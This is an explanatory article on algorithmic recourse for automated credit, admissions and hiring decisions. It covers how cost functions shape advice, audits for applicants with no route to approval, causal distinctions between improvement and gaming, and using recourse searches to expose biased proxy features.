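Ustun and colleagues suggest a related audit that finds the cheapest route to approval using only features that affect creditworthiness, then repeats the search with easily manipulated features included. For the invented applicant, the cheapest route costs €1,500 without the cards and €50 with them. The search can't determine which features belong in which group.

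### A worked example: test scores and grades

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano show how much depends on the cost function with a hypothetical university that admits an applicant if

0.5 × SAT/1500 + 0.5 × GPA/3 ≥ 1

The SAT is an American admissions test, and the GPA is the applicant's average school grade on a scale from 0 to 4. A student with an SAT score of 1200 and a GPA of 3.0 gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and is refused. The student could gain the missing 0.1 by scoring 300 more points on the SAT (0.5 × 300/1500 = 0.1) or by raising their GPA by 0.6 (0.5 × 0.6/3 = 0.1).

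To compare the two, someone has to decide how many SAT points take as much effort to gain as a given rise in GPA. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano put the effort at 300 for the SAT and 600 for the GPA, and conclude that the student should retake the test. But they also say that 0.1 of GPA is as hard to gain as 10 SAT points. At that rate, the effort for the GPA is only 60, and the student should raise the GPA instead. An effort of 600 would require 0.1 of GPA to be as hard to gain as 100 SAT points.

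| 0.1 of GPA is as hard as | Effort to gain 0.6 GPA | Effort to gain 300 SAT points | Cheapest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 SAT points | 60 | 300 | Raise the GPA |
| 50 SAT points | 300 | 300 | Either |
| 100 SAT points | 600 | 300 | Retake the SAT |

The student and the university's rule are the same in every row. The data on past applicants can't show which row is right either, because it records what people scored and not how hard they worked. The right row also differs from person to person, since some students find a one-off test easy to improve on and others do better with coursework. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object to using the average or most common cost for everyone, because that favours the majority. Similarly, Ustun and colleagues put several items in a flipset because any one of them may be impossible in a way that only the applicant knows about.

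### People with no route to approval

No cost function can help some people, because the model rejects every record they could attain. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, test for this with a *reachable set*, the list of all records a person could attain through permitted actions. The auditor builds the list and runs the model on each record. If the model rejects them all, the person has no route to approval. This works for any type of model, and the auditor can reuse the lists when the model changes. The method can prove that no route exists only when the features take discrete values, such as whole numbers or categories.

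Their small example has 150 past applicants and two yes-or-no features: whether the person has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but not back. Of the 42 people with yes for both, 27 did not repay, so the most accurate rule refuses that group and approves everyone else. The other 15 repaid, but applicants like them can never leave the group. Once the lender refuses everyone in the group, it also stops collecting the repayment records that might show which of them would repay.

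On a home-equity credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, a standard logistic regression left 22.2 per cent of refused applicants with no route to approval. When Kothari and colleagues enforced only simple limits, such as whole numbers and features that can only rise, about 99 per cent of refused applicants appeared to have one. The simple limits missed links between features, such as the fact that nobody can add two years of account history without getting two years older. Software that ignores such links can give impossible advice without warning. The program from Ustun and colleagues did so for 41.1 per cent of the people the logistic regression refused. DiCE, another tool for generating counterfactuals, did so for 42.1 per cent of those refused by XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees.

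These audits use only indisputable limits, such as those set by time and arithmetic. They can prove that a model leaves some people no way to change its decision, but they cannot prove that everyone has one, because real applicants also face limits of money, health and law. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of an undocumented immigrant, who may be unable to open the savings account that a flipset lists as an easy change.

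### How many changes would work?

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, score each feature by the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. In their small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. The model would approve them with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

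For the logistic regression on the FICO data, 41.0 per cent of refused applicants could win approval by changing one feature, 36.8 per cent had to change several together, and 22.2 per cent had no way to win approval. Lenders often choose which reasons to give with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features according to how much each contributed. A feature can contribute heavily to a refusal even if the applicant cannot reverse the decision by changing it. Cheon and colleagues found that 77.3 per cent of the lists SHAP produced, each with up to four features, contained none that could reverse the decision by itself.

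Two papers report different results for XGBoost. Kothari and colleagues found that 22.3 per cent of the people it refused on the FICO data had no route to approval. That was fewer than with a random forest, another model made of decision trees, so they suggest choosing XGBoost. Cheon and colleagues report 53.1 per cent for XGBoost on what appears to be the same data, which would reverse the choice. Both papers give the same figures for the logistic regression and the random forest, so the difference probably comes from how each team tuned its XGBoost model. For this reason, a lender should audit the exact model it plans to use.

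A list of responsive features can also mislead if it omits how much, or in which direction, a feature must change. One applicant in Cheon and colleagues' tests was using 99 per cent of their available credit. They would be approved if they cut this to 66 per cent or to anything below about 50 per cent, but not if they cut it to 55 per cent. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could get the loan by changing their income only if it fell by at least $581.

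The score also weighs every permitted value equally, so 2/3 is not a real applicant's chance of success. It does not measure any benefit to the lender either. If the invented applicant can only add cards or savings, both features score 1, because one more of either is enough.

### How should anyone test a cost function?

Most research on recourse reports the average cost of its advice, so the quality of the results depends on the cost function. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, argues that no single measure is enough because the aims of recourse conflict. Its measure of overall cost is still Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the old record and the new one. As with the law students, the meaning of that distance depends on how the features are scaled.

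*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) lets people set their own limits and say which changes they would prefer. This complicates evaluation because a person who rates a change as half as hard halves its weighted cost without making the change any smaller. The paper therefore reports costs with all personal weights set to 1. This makes the comparison fair but removes the information about how hard each person finds the changes. The paper leaves richer measures of effort to future work.

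Madaan and Bedathur (2026), in *Follow the Herd*, try to learn costs from what people have done. If people in a similar position often made a change, their method treats it as cheap, with

cost ∝ −log(probability of moving from the present record to the new one)

Suppose that in a typical year 20 per cent of people like the invented applicant open another card and 5 per cent save another month of living costs. With natural logarithms the costs are 1.6 and 3.0, so opening a card still has the lower cost. The method needs no expert to set the costs, and it can reveal that some changes never happen. But people may avoid a step because it is hard, because they don't want it or because nobody told them it would help, and the records look the same in each case. Madaan and Bedathur report lower costs than earlier methods, measured with a cost function that an expert wrote for each dataset. Two of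 their three datasets are synthetic, and the third adds invented life histories to census-type records.

In a simulation, researchers can set the true difficulty of each change. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) estimates these difficulties, then scores its advice using the true ones. Its advice had an average difficulty of 0.059, compared with 0.30 for the method of Ustun and colleagues, although the tests used the same conditions in which the new method had trained. A real lender doesn't know the true difficulties, but it can vary its assumptions, as Avasarala and colleagues did when they reran their experiments with several sets of difficulties, including equal values for all features and lower values for features earlier in the causal chain. Their main patterns persisted. This supports conclusions about their algorithms in general, but one applicant's advice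 can still reverse, as the student's did.

An average cost also doesn't show who is unable to pay. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) gives each person a budget, the most they are willing and able to spend, and notes that even the cheapest valid advice may exceed it. With a budget of €500, the invented applicant can afford only the card. If the lender removes the card from the flipset, the applicant can't afford any of the remaining advice, and its average cost would not reveal this. A useful report would state how many people can afford at least one item and how often the advice works. Jabbari plots cost against validity because cheaper advice may be less likely to succeed.

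### When correct arithmetic gives bad advice

A better cost function cannot fix advice that names a feature to change but not an action to take. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) start from this gap between features and actions in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A person told to raise their income could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and the letter does not specify which. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of this gap, in which the applicant changes the feature in a way the lender did not imagine.

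The student's GPA has the same problem. Suppose the 3.0 is the average of 24 course grades. To reach 3.6, the student would need perfect marks in 36 more courses, since (24 × 3.0 + 36 × 4.0)/60 = 3.6. Following the advice to "raise your GPA by 0.6" would take more courses than the student has completed so far, even though the change looks modest on the scale.

One action can also change several features, as with the software engineer's new job, so an applicant who reaches the stated income may still be refused. Conversely, an applicant who stays in the same job and waits for a raise gains both income and length of employment, and may need a smaller raise than the letter says. Barocas and colleagues describe a person who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the job for six more months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they might as well wait. Comparing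 these options requires a cost function that includes time.

A short letter can leave out features that affect the decision. If it mentions income and debt but not length of employment, the applicant may change careers while paying off the debt, and be rejected because of a feature they didn't know mattered. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must not change, or asking for slightly more than the minimum change to leave a margin.

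Following a lender's advice can affect other parts of a person's life. A lender may advise someone to build up their length of employment when they are about to change jobs for better health insurance. Staying would help them get the loan, but they would miss out on the better insurance. A pay rise, by contrast, would benefit the applicant beyond getting the loan approved, so the easiest change in the flipset may not be the best one. The lender could give better advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because a lender would have to intrude on people's privacy to respect their choices.

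An applicant who follows the advice may be approved for a loan they didn't want. One flipset from Ustun and colleagues' tests on German credit data includes cutting the requested loan from $7,432 to $912, which may not cover what the person needed. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about interest rates. A careful borrower who follows advice on getting any loan may get only an expensive one, when a low-interest loan required different steps from the start.

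### Actions that conflict, and advice that only assigns blame

The changes in a flipset can each be possible alone but impossible together. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a person who could leave work and borrow money for a master's degree, or work overtime and pay off debts, but could hardly do both. A programmer who knows of a conflict can add a constraint that allows either feature to change but not both. This doesn't prevent conflicts between the advice of different organisations. An academic who fails to find a job may get reasonable but incompatible advice from research universities, which tell them to publish more, and small teaching colleges, which tell them to stop publishing and teach.

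Some advice is so demanding that people mostly take it to mean the refusal is their own fault. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could qualify only by having risky surgery. They worry that people who cannot reasonably follow such advice will blame themselves for not following it, and they ask whether it is humane to offer it.

Leaving it out also has a drawback, since the applicant might want the surgery, or might stop applying if they knew the truth. Cheon and colleagues propose giving no list of features to people who have no route to approval and alerting the developers or a regulator instead. Barocas and colleagues give a reason to tell the applicant too, which is that someone refused because of things they cannot control may need to know that to contest the decision. An honest letter can say that no realistic change would reverse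 the decision and explain how to challenge it, without recommending an extreme change.

### A checklist for reading a flipset

1. **Is the record correct?** If not, appeal before changing anything.
2. **What would the person do on Monday?** Replace each change of feature with an action, and estimate the time and money it would take.
3. **What else would move?** Recalculate the score with every feature the action affects, including those the letter leaves out.
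4. **Whose costs are these?** Find out who set them, and whether doubling or halving one would change the advice.
5. **Would a near miss or an overshoot still work?** Test values on both sides of the one stated.
6. **Can this person do everything in the item together, and afford it?** Check it against their other commitments and any advice from other organisations.
7. **What exactly would they get?** Compare the amount and the interest rate with what they asked for.
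8. **Would the action change the target?** If the lender would be no more likely to get its money back, the flipset has found a weakness in the rule.

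## Telling improvement from gaming

Searching a decision rule cannot show whether an action would change the target, because that depends on cause and effect outside the rule. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a software company that finds that people who contribute to open-source projects tend to be better engineers. Contributing may make people more skilled, or skilled people may be more likely to contribute. The company's records could look the same in either case, but in the second, someone who contributes more just to impress the company would not become a better engineer.

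### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* shows the difference with arrows, each pointing from a direct cause to its effect. The arrow runs from contributions to skill in the first world and from skill to contributions in the second. A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each item in the graph, which determines its value from its direct causes and everything the graph leaves out.

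An *intervention* sets a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. To find its effects, we erase the arrows that lead into that variable, give it its new value and follow the remaining arrows forward. Setting contributions higher raises skill if contributions cause skill, but leaves skill unchanged if skill causes contributions, because the intervention erases the only arrow between them.

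Two things can also be correlated because they share a cause. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of an insurer whose data link minivans with low risk because defensive drivers tend to own them. The insurer cannot observe how defensively anyone drives. Someone who buys a minivan to look like a better risk still drives as they did before. The third credit card in the invented loan is the same kind of case, with steady income as the hidden cause.

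*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) explains that such features can still help a rule predict because they carry information about causes that the organisation can't observe.

### What counts as encouraging improvement

Miller and colleagues combine a causal graph with a model of how people respond to a rule. Each person chooses the action with the largest benefit after subtracting its cost, and the graph determines what that action does to the target. They then define the improvement that a rule *f* encourages as

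*I*(*f*) = average target after people respond to *f* − average target before

If *I*(*f*) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, in their terminology, it encourages gaming. They point out that *I*(*f*) is the effect of a treatment, namely exposure to the rule.

By this definition, a rule can encourage improvement even if most people game it. Suppose ten applicants respond to the software company's rule. Four take a course that raises their skill by 10 points, and six use a tool that posts meaningless code. Average skill still rises by 4 points. Advice should therefore be based on the other version that Miller and colleagues give, which averages only over people with the same starting features. The definition also counts a rule that nobody responds to as gaming, because *I*(*f*) is then zero. An auditor should report that case separately.

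Encouraging improvement is also a different aim from predicting accurately. Horowitz and Rosenfeld note that any change in the target, even an improvement, can make predictions less accurate. For example, if a correctly refused applicant becomes qualified but still scores just below the threshold, refusing them is now a mistake.

### Effect features can reward real effort

It would be convenient if an auditor could just check whether a rule uses effect features. Miller and colleagues show that this doesn't work, using an example in which *X* causes *Y* and *Y* causes *Z*:

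*Y* = *X* + chance

*Z* = *Y* + chance

The target is *Y*, and the rule looks only at *Z*. To make this concrete, let *X* be programming practice, *Y* skill and *Z* published projects. An applicant who changes practice by *x* and published projects by *z* gains *z* points of score and pays

½(*px*² + 2*kxz* + *rz*²)

The numbers *p* and *r* set the cost of changing each feature alone, and *k* determines how the two costs interact. If *k* is negative, changing both features in the same direction costs less than the sum of the separate costs, perhaps because practice produces projects that are ready to publish. If *k* is positive, it costs more, perhaps because time spent practising leaves less time for polishing a portfolio.

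The applicant's best choice satisfies *px* + *kz* = 0 and *kx* + *rz* = 1. Miller and colleagues set *pr* − *k*² = 1, which gives *x* = −*k* and *z* = *p*. Each unit of practice adds one unit of skill, so *I*(*f*) = −*k*. The table uses *p* = *r* = 1 when *k* is zero and *p* = *r* = 1.25 in the other two rows.

| *k* | Change in practice | Change in published projects | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
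| −0.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| +0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 |

In the first row, publishing the extra projects without practising would cost 0.98, while doing both costs 0.63, so the applicant practises. In the last row, the rule makes applicants *less* skilled, because they give up practice to polish their portfolios. The graph and the rule are the same in every row, so knowing that a rule uses an effect feature isn't enough to tell whether it encourages gaming. An auditor also needs to know how easily people can raise that feature without changing its cause. An exam mark, for example, is an effect of what a student knows, but the exam still rewards study as long as cheating is harder than learning.

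Changing a causal feature does not guarantee improvement. Miller and colleagues describe a case where the feature affects the outcome only by multiplying a chance factor that averages zero. Similarly, the stake on a fair coin toss determines how much the gambler wins or loses, but changing it does not raise average winnings.

### Why past records are not enough

Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. They consider a procedure that takes a dataset and a measure of how hard it is for people to change their features, and always either returns a rule that raises the average value of the target or correctly reports that none exists. They show that anyone with this procedure could use it to discover causes.

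Suppose someone knows that contributions and skill are directly linked, but not which causes which. They would do the following:

1. Declare skill to be the target.
2. Set the costs so that people can change their contributions for free, while any other change costs more than it could be worth.
3. Ask the procedure for a rule that raises average skill.

The procedure returns such a rule if contributions cause skill. It reports failure if skill causes contributions, because changing contributions then cannot affect skill. Either result shows the direction of the arrow, so one request for each link gives the directions of all the arrows in the graph.

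The proof assumes that whenever one thing causes another, some change in the first raises the average of the second. The coin toss violates this, but the assumption holds for a broad family of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

Past records alone cannot, in general, settle the direction of a causal arrow, so the imagined procedure needs more information, which experiments can supply. Miller and colleagues stress that the task poses no new computational barrier beyond the ordinary limits of causal inference.

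A similar proof applies to costs. Some earlier research assumed that an action costs more the more it raises the target, and nothing if it doesn't raise it. Anyone who could construct such a cost function from data could also use it to determine the causal directions. A decision-maker therefore can't avoid the causal question by setting costs carefully.

An organisation without a causal model may still find a rule that encourages improvement, by luck or because the rule's designer knows the field well, since the theorem only covers procedures that always succeed. More past records of the same kind won't show whether a rule encourages improvement, but an experiment or a follow-up of people who acted on advice might. If a supplier promises that its score rewards improvement, an auditor can ask which causal links the promise depends on and what evidence supports them. A plausible story isn't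 enough. Rewarding punctuality, for example, sounds likely to raise productivity, but the evidence Miller and colleagues cite suggests otherwise.

### Three kinds of advice

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) sets out three ways to choose advice. Each minimizes cost, but under different conditions. In the formulas, *x* is the person's current record, *f* is the decision rule, *t* is the required level of confidence, and do(*a*) means that the person takes action *a*.

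**Counterfactual explanation:** minimise cost(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) = approval

**Causal recourse:** minimise cost(*x*, *a*), subject to P(approval afterwards | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*

**Improvement-focused recourse:** minimise cost(*x*, *a*), subject to P(qualified afterwards | *x*, do(*a*)) ≥ *t*

A counterfactual explanation gives a set of feature values that would change the decision, without accounting for how changing one feature affects the others. Causal recourse identifies an action and includes its effects on the other features. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) illustrates the difference with a loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The rule approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. A counterfactual explanation would give a target salary of $100,000 or a target balance of $30,000. If people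 save 30 per cent of their salary, a rise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

Advice can also fail when it ignores how changing one feature affects others. Karimi and colleagues describe a model that predicts a better rice yield at a higher altitude. Moving the paddy uphill also lowers its temperature, which may cancel the predicted gain. They prove that changing exactly the features listed in a counterfactual explanation will generally produce the feature values it describes only if none of those features affects any others.

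Causal recourse still aims only at approval. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) introduced the third kind of advice, improvement-focused recourse, in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. Their example is a hospital that uses a model to decide which untested visitors are unlikely to have Covid. Cough drops may hide a visitor's symptoms and change the prediction without affecting whether the visitor is infected. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse can both recommend the cough drops, while improvement-focused recourse would recommend something that lowers the risk of infection, such as vaccination.

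An invented hiring case shows where the three kinds of advice diverge. A company wants engineers with a skill of at least 10, which it cannot observe. Skill equals 4 plus months of training, and people normally publish as many projects as they have points of skill. The company uses this formula:

predicted skill = ½ × (4 + months of training + published projects)

The formula exactly predicts the skill of anyone who publishes projects in the normal way. An applicant with two months of training and six projects has an actual and predicted skill of 6, and is refused. Each further month of training costs €500. The applicant can also buy ready-made projects, which teach them nothing.

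| Price of a bought project | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| €300 | Buy eight projects (€2,400) | Train for four months (€2,000) | Train for four months (€2,000) |
| €100 | Buy eight projects (€800) | Buy eight projects (€800) | Train for four months (€2,000) |

The counterfactual search treats the features as independent, so each month of training seems to add only half a point. Causal recourse also counts the extra published project that a month of training leads to, which makes the month worth a full point. At €300 a project, causal recourse therefore recommends training, but only because training is the cheaper way to get approved. At €100, it recommends gaming, while the improvement-focused advice does not change.

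The 2022 paper argues that organisations should give improvement-focused advice partly because of what they can promise applicants. If an employer guarantees to accept anyone who follows gaming advice, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it makes no promise, applicants may pay for the projects and still be refused. An accurate rule, by contrast, should accept applicants who have really improved.

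König and colleagues also explain why they don't require advice to meet both the improvement and approval conditions. If improvement leads to approval, the approval condition adds nothing. If it doesn't, the condition would rule out a useful and possibly easier option because of a fault in the predictor. They would rather use the same causal knowledge to build a predictor whose output reflects the improvement when the person reapplies.

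König and colleagues' argument does not help an applicant who can afford gaming but not training. Withholding the gaming advice may spare them a job they can't do, but it leaves them with no affordable way to get hired.

### Working with part of a causal model

Improvement-focused recourse has two versions, which need different amounts of causal knowledge. The individualised version uses the full structural causal model. It estimates the person's unobserved circumstances from their record, applies the action in the model and calculates how likely they are to become qualified.

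The other version needs only the graph, but it also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It builds on *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), which treats the underlying equations as unknown. This version estimates an action's average effect among people who share all the features that the action doesn't affect. For vaccination, these could be people with the same postcode. The estimate can't use the visitor's present symptoms, because vaccination may change them, and people who have strong symptoms *after* vaccination are a different group from people who had them before. The estimate is therefore less accurate for an individual than the full model's.

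König and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an organisation that doesn't know the equation producing the target can restrict advice to the target's causes. This removes the bought projects and the minivan, and it loses no useful advice, since only changes to causes can improve the target. The existing score then has to predict what happens after the change, and it may fail. It can predict this if the organisation observes all the target's direct causes, all its direct effects and all the other direct causes of those effects. The paper's guarantee of improvement also assumes that the model predicted perfectly before the change. Advice that takes people outside the range of past records needs extra care.

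More recent work still needs a graph. Avasarala and colleagues draw the arrows first, then estimate their strengths by regression, and leave uncertainty about the graph to future research. In one of their tests, nobody could change their savings directly, but savings still changed substantially because people changed other features that affect them. An auditor who looked only at the features named in the advice would have missed this change.

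### Learning from people who follow advice

Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) try to do without a causal graph in *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement*. Their program advises refused applicants one at a time, records the outcomes of those who follow the advice, and uses them to choose advice for later applicants. Miller and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because acting on advice is an intervention and the outcomes are new causal evidence.

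In the main version, the program starts with a fixed list of records that the decision rule would approve. The possible advice for an applicant is to change their record to match one of these. The program estimates how often people who reach each record succeed, and adds a bonus for records it knows little about so that it keeps trying them. It aims for the highest value of

chance that the person follows the advice × chance that they succeed

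The first chance falls exponentially as the advice gets harder to follow. Kanamori and colleagues prove that the average result approaches the best available from the list as more people receive advice. A second version can learn without knowing in advance how hard the advice is to follow, but it lacks this guarantee.

This aim can favour easy advice that often fails. Suppose 37 per cent of people given easy advice follow it and half of those succeed, while 14 per cent of people given hard advice follow it and 90 per cent of those succeed. The easy advice scores 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.185 and the hard advice 0.14 × 0.9 = 0.126, so the program selects the easy advice. This helps the most people, but half of those who follow the advice get nothing for their effort. An organisation that uses this method should therefore report the success rate among followers separately.

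Kanamori and colleagues tested their programs on credit, diabetes and criminal-justice data, using a sequence of 1,000 people for each. Both versions led to improvement more often than either a method that chose the advice people were most likely to follow or one that tried to screen out untrustworthy changes. But nobody in these datasets had followed any advice, so the test had to estimate what would have happened. When a program advised someone to match another person's record, the test used the other person's outcome, with some added noise, as the estimate.

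That assumes people who acquire a record do as well as people who already had it, which is not true for the third credit card. The experiments therefore show that the programs can learn from feedback, but not that they can detect gaming. In real use, the feedback would come from people who had acted on the advice, so the program could learn that a certain record leads to poor results. But it would still average together everyone who reached that record, whether by training or by buying projects.

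Kanamori and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles: outcomes may take years to appear, people may follow advice only partly, and tracking them raises privacy concerns. The first applicants also receive advice before the program has learned much. An organisation should tell them so, because they bear the risk of the experiment.

### One record, several ways to get it

Sorting features into causal and non-causal can mislead, because people can often change the same feature either by improving or by gaming it. A certificate can come from 200 hours of study or from paying a website that sells certificates. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with students who can raise an exam score by working hard or by hiring someone to sit the exam for them.

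In their model, cheating gives the student the same range of scores as a qualified person, but the college may catch them. Studying makes the student qualified only some of the time. Otherwise, it raises their score slightly and leaves them unqualified. Suppose qualified people pass the exam 80 per cent of the time and students who studied without success pass 30 per cent of the time. If studying works half the time and the college catches one cheat in ten, the chances of admission are:

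studying: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

cheating: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Cheating gives a student a 17-percentage-point better chance of admission than studying. A student who cares only about admission will cheat unless the added drawbacks of cheating matter to them at least as much as that advantage. If better teaching makes studying work 80 per cent of the time, the chance of admission from studying rises to 0.70 and the advantage of cheating falls to 2 points. Catching three cheats in ten cuts it to 1 point.

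The causal approach can handle this objection if the graph includes actions. Studying has an arrow to skill and, through skill, to the certificate, while buying a certificate has an arrow only to the certificate. Listing "certificate" as a cause of skill confuses the document with the studying that usually lies behind it. Similarly, in the example in König and colleagues' 2025 paper, a master's degree improves an applicant and automated posts to the code-sharing site GitHub do not. The degree counts as a cause of improvement because of the study it normally involves.

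The objection is still partly valid, because nobody can list every way to change a feature without improving what it is meant to measure, and new ways appear. An organisation can recommend a specific action, such as completing a named course with a supervised exam, but it can't make people choose that action.

A student who works hard and learns nothing may still score higher. This counts as gaming under the causal definition because the target, what the student knows, hasn't changed. The definition is based on an action's effect rather than the person's intent, so it gives no reason to blame the student.

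### When gaming looks justified

Under the causal definition, an applicant who changes their name on a CV to get past a biased screen is also gaming, because a new name does not improve job performance. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think such a change may be justified. König and colleagues (2022) also say that gaming may be justified when a predictor performs a morally questionable task.

These cases count against defining "gaming" as wrongdoing. Miller and colleagues separate the causal question of whether an action changes the target from the moral question of whether the person may take it, which depends on the rule as well as the action. They note that people usually treat gaming as bad and improvement as good, and that this judgement usually reflects the view of whoever runs the system. They also cite research arguing that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over the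 rules used to judge them, whether or not their actions count as gaming.

One useful test is to ask what the decision would have been without the objectionable feature. If a job-seeker was rejected only because of their name, changing it on the CV just corrects an error in the screening. Other cases are less clear, because an applicant who removes their date of birth to avoid age discrimination may also hide that they are too young to hold a licence the job requires.

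Even when an applicant is justified in gaming, the organisation should not recommend it. An employer that told people to change their names would know that its screen was biased and would be making applicants work around the bias. The screen would also keep penalising everyone who didn't follow the advice. But an independent adviser who can't change the screen may reasonably tell a client what works.

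Leaving such actions out of advice letters must not hide the bias, so König and colleagues (2021) propose letting people request a separate audit explanation that shows everything the rule rewards, including ways to game it.

### Classifying an action with partial knowledge

An organisation can classify each recommended action without a complete causal model if it allows "unknown" as an answer.

1. List the ways in which the person could produce the new record, and assess each separately, including the cheapest empty one.
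2. Ask whether the feature should count in this decision at all. If it shouldn't, leave it out of the advice and change the rule.
3. Draw the arrows from the action to the target, and include common causes that nobody measured. Next to each arrow, write down whether the evidence is an experiment, a well-understood mechanism or only a correlation.
4. If the action raises the score but no route leads to the target, classify it as gaming. Keep it in the audit and out of the advice.
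5. If there is a route, estimate how likely this person is to become qualified, or use the average for similar people. Check whether the action takes time or money from something that matters more for the target.
6. If the experts disagree about an arrow, calculate the result both with it and without it. Where the answer changes, classify the action as unknown.
7. Recommend an unknown action only if it would benefit the person even if the arrow turned out not to exist, tell them about the doubt, and record what happens to those who try it.

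| Action | Route to the target | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Take a supervised programming course | Study raises skill | Improvement, if the course teaches well |
| Buy ready-made projects | None | Gaming |
| Buy a minivan to lower an insurance score | None, because defensive driving explains the link | Gaming |
| Change a name that a biased screen penalises | None, and the name should not count | Gaming, possibly justified; change the screen |
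| Contribute to open-source projects | Disputed, because skill may come first | Unknown until someone follows up people who tried it |

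## Using recourse to find biased proxies

A job-seeker who gets an interview only after changing their name has found a fault in the employer's screening process. An auditor can search for such faults systematically by computing which changes would have reversed each refusal and picking out the features that should not have mattered. Comparing approval rates can show that a process refuses women more often than men, but not which feature is responsible.

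One résumé-screening tool favoured applicants named Jared. According to OnLabor's *What's the Deal with Algorithmic Discrimination*, that name and having played lacrosse were the two factors the tool rated most predictive of success as an employee, so it was in effect selecting by wealth and race. An auditor who changed one feature at a time in a refused application would find that a new first name could reverse the decision, which few employers would defend. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano took the case from a news report, so it is weak evidence of how much either feature counted.

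Recourse software can show that a feature affects decisions, but not that it is a biased proxy. The auditor also needs to know each applicant's group to check for a difference between groups, and needs evidence about the target to judge whether the feature's link to it justifies that difference.

### Advice and audits need different settings

An applicant can't go back and play lacrosse at high school, so software that writes advice letters will leave lacrosse out and suggest something possible, such as another year of experience. The applicant gets usable advice but doesn't find out that lacrosse affected the decision.

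*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a similar example. A bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old, mainly because of age. Being five to ten years younger would have reversed the decision, and so would having $50,000 less debt and earning $20,000 more a year. If the bank's letter lists only changes the applicant can make, it mentions the debt and income but not age, so the applicant has no reason to challenge the bank over age.

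König and colleagues (2021) argue that explaining a model for an audit and giving advice are separate tasks. An audit explanation should describe the model as completely and faithfully as possible, while advice is deliberately selective because it has to suit the person and the world they act in. König and colleagues add that the two converge if a model can predict accurately using only the causes of the target.

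Limiting a search to realistic records can also hide a proxy. Suppose that all the men in a hiring dataset are tall and all the women are short. Software limited to realistic records would never advise a woman to be taller, because no woman in the data is tall. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023) argue in *PreCoF* that an audit should allow such advice, since it may reveal that height is standing in for sex.

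| Setting | Advice letter | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Features that may change | Only those this person can change | All of them, including age, name and school history |
| Unrealistic records | Excluded | Allowed |
| Effects of one change on other features | Included | Left out when testing what the model responds to |
| Results to keep | A few affordable options | Every change that reverses the decision |
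| People covered | One applicant | Everyone refused |

An auditor still needs the advice settings, but only to compare how much work each group would have to do to get approval.

### An invented interview screen

A company invites applicants to interview if they score at least 9 on this formula:

score = test mark + 3 if the applicant played a club sport at school

In one hiring round, 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, all with a test mark of 7. Anyone with a sport scores 10 and gets an interview, while everyone else scores 7. Raising a test mark by two points takes 80 hours of study.

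| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Played a club sport | 60 | 10 |
| Refused | 40 | 90 |
| Refused only for want of a sport | 40 | 90 |
| Study needed per refused person | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| Average burden per applicant | 32 hours | 72 hours |

Under the advice settings, all 130 refused people get the same letter, which tells them to raise their mark by two points and doesn't mention sport. Under the audit settings, adding a sport reverses all 130 refusals.

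Each refused person needs 80 hours whichever group they belong to, so an auditor who averages over refused people finds no difference between the groups. But the average over all applicants is 40 × 80 / 100 = 32 hours in group A and 90 × 80 / 100 = 72 hours in group B, because the screen refuses far more people in group B.

A full audit would go as follows:

1. **Compute the changes that reverse each refusal.** Let every feature vary, and keep all the results rather than just the cheapest.
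2. **Count how often each feature recurs.** Note whether it reverses the decision alone or only together with others.
3. **Compare the groups.** Divide each count by the number of people refused and by the number who applied. Then run the search again under the advice settings to compare the effort required.
4. **Test the link to the target.** Use a measure of the target that the model did not train on.
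5. **Refit the model without the feature.** Check the accuracy, the difference between groups and the new list of recurring features, in case another proxy has taken its place.

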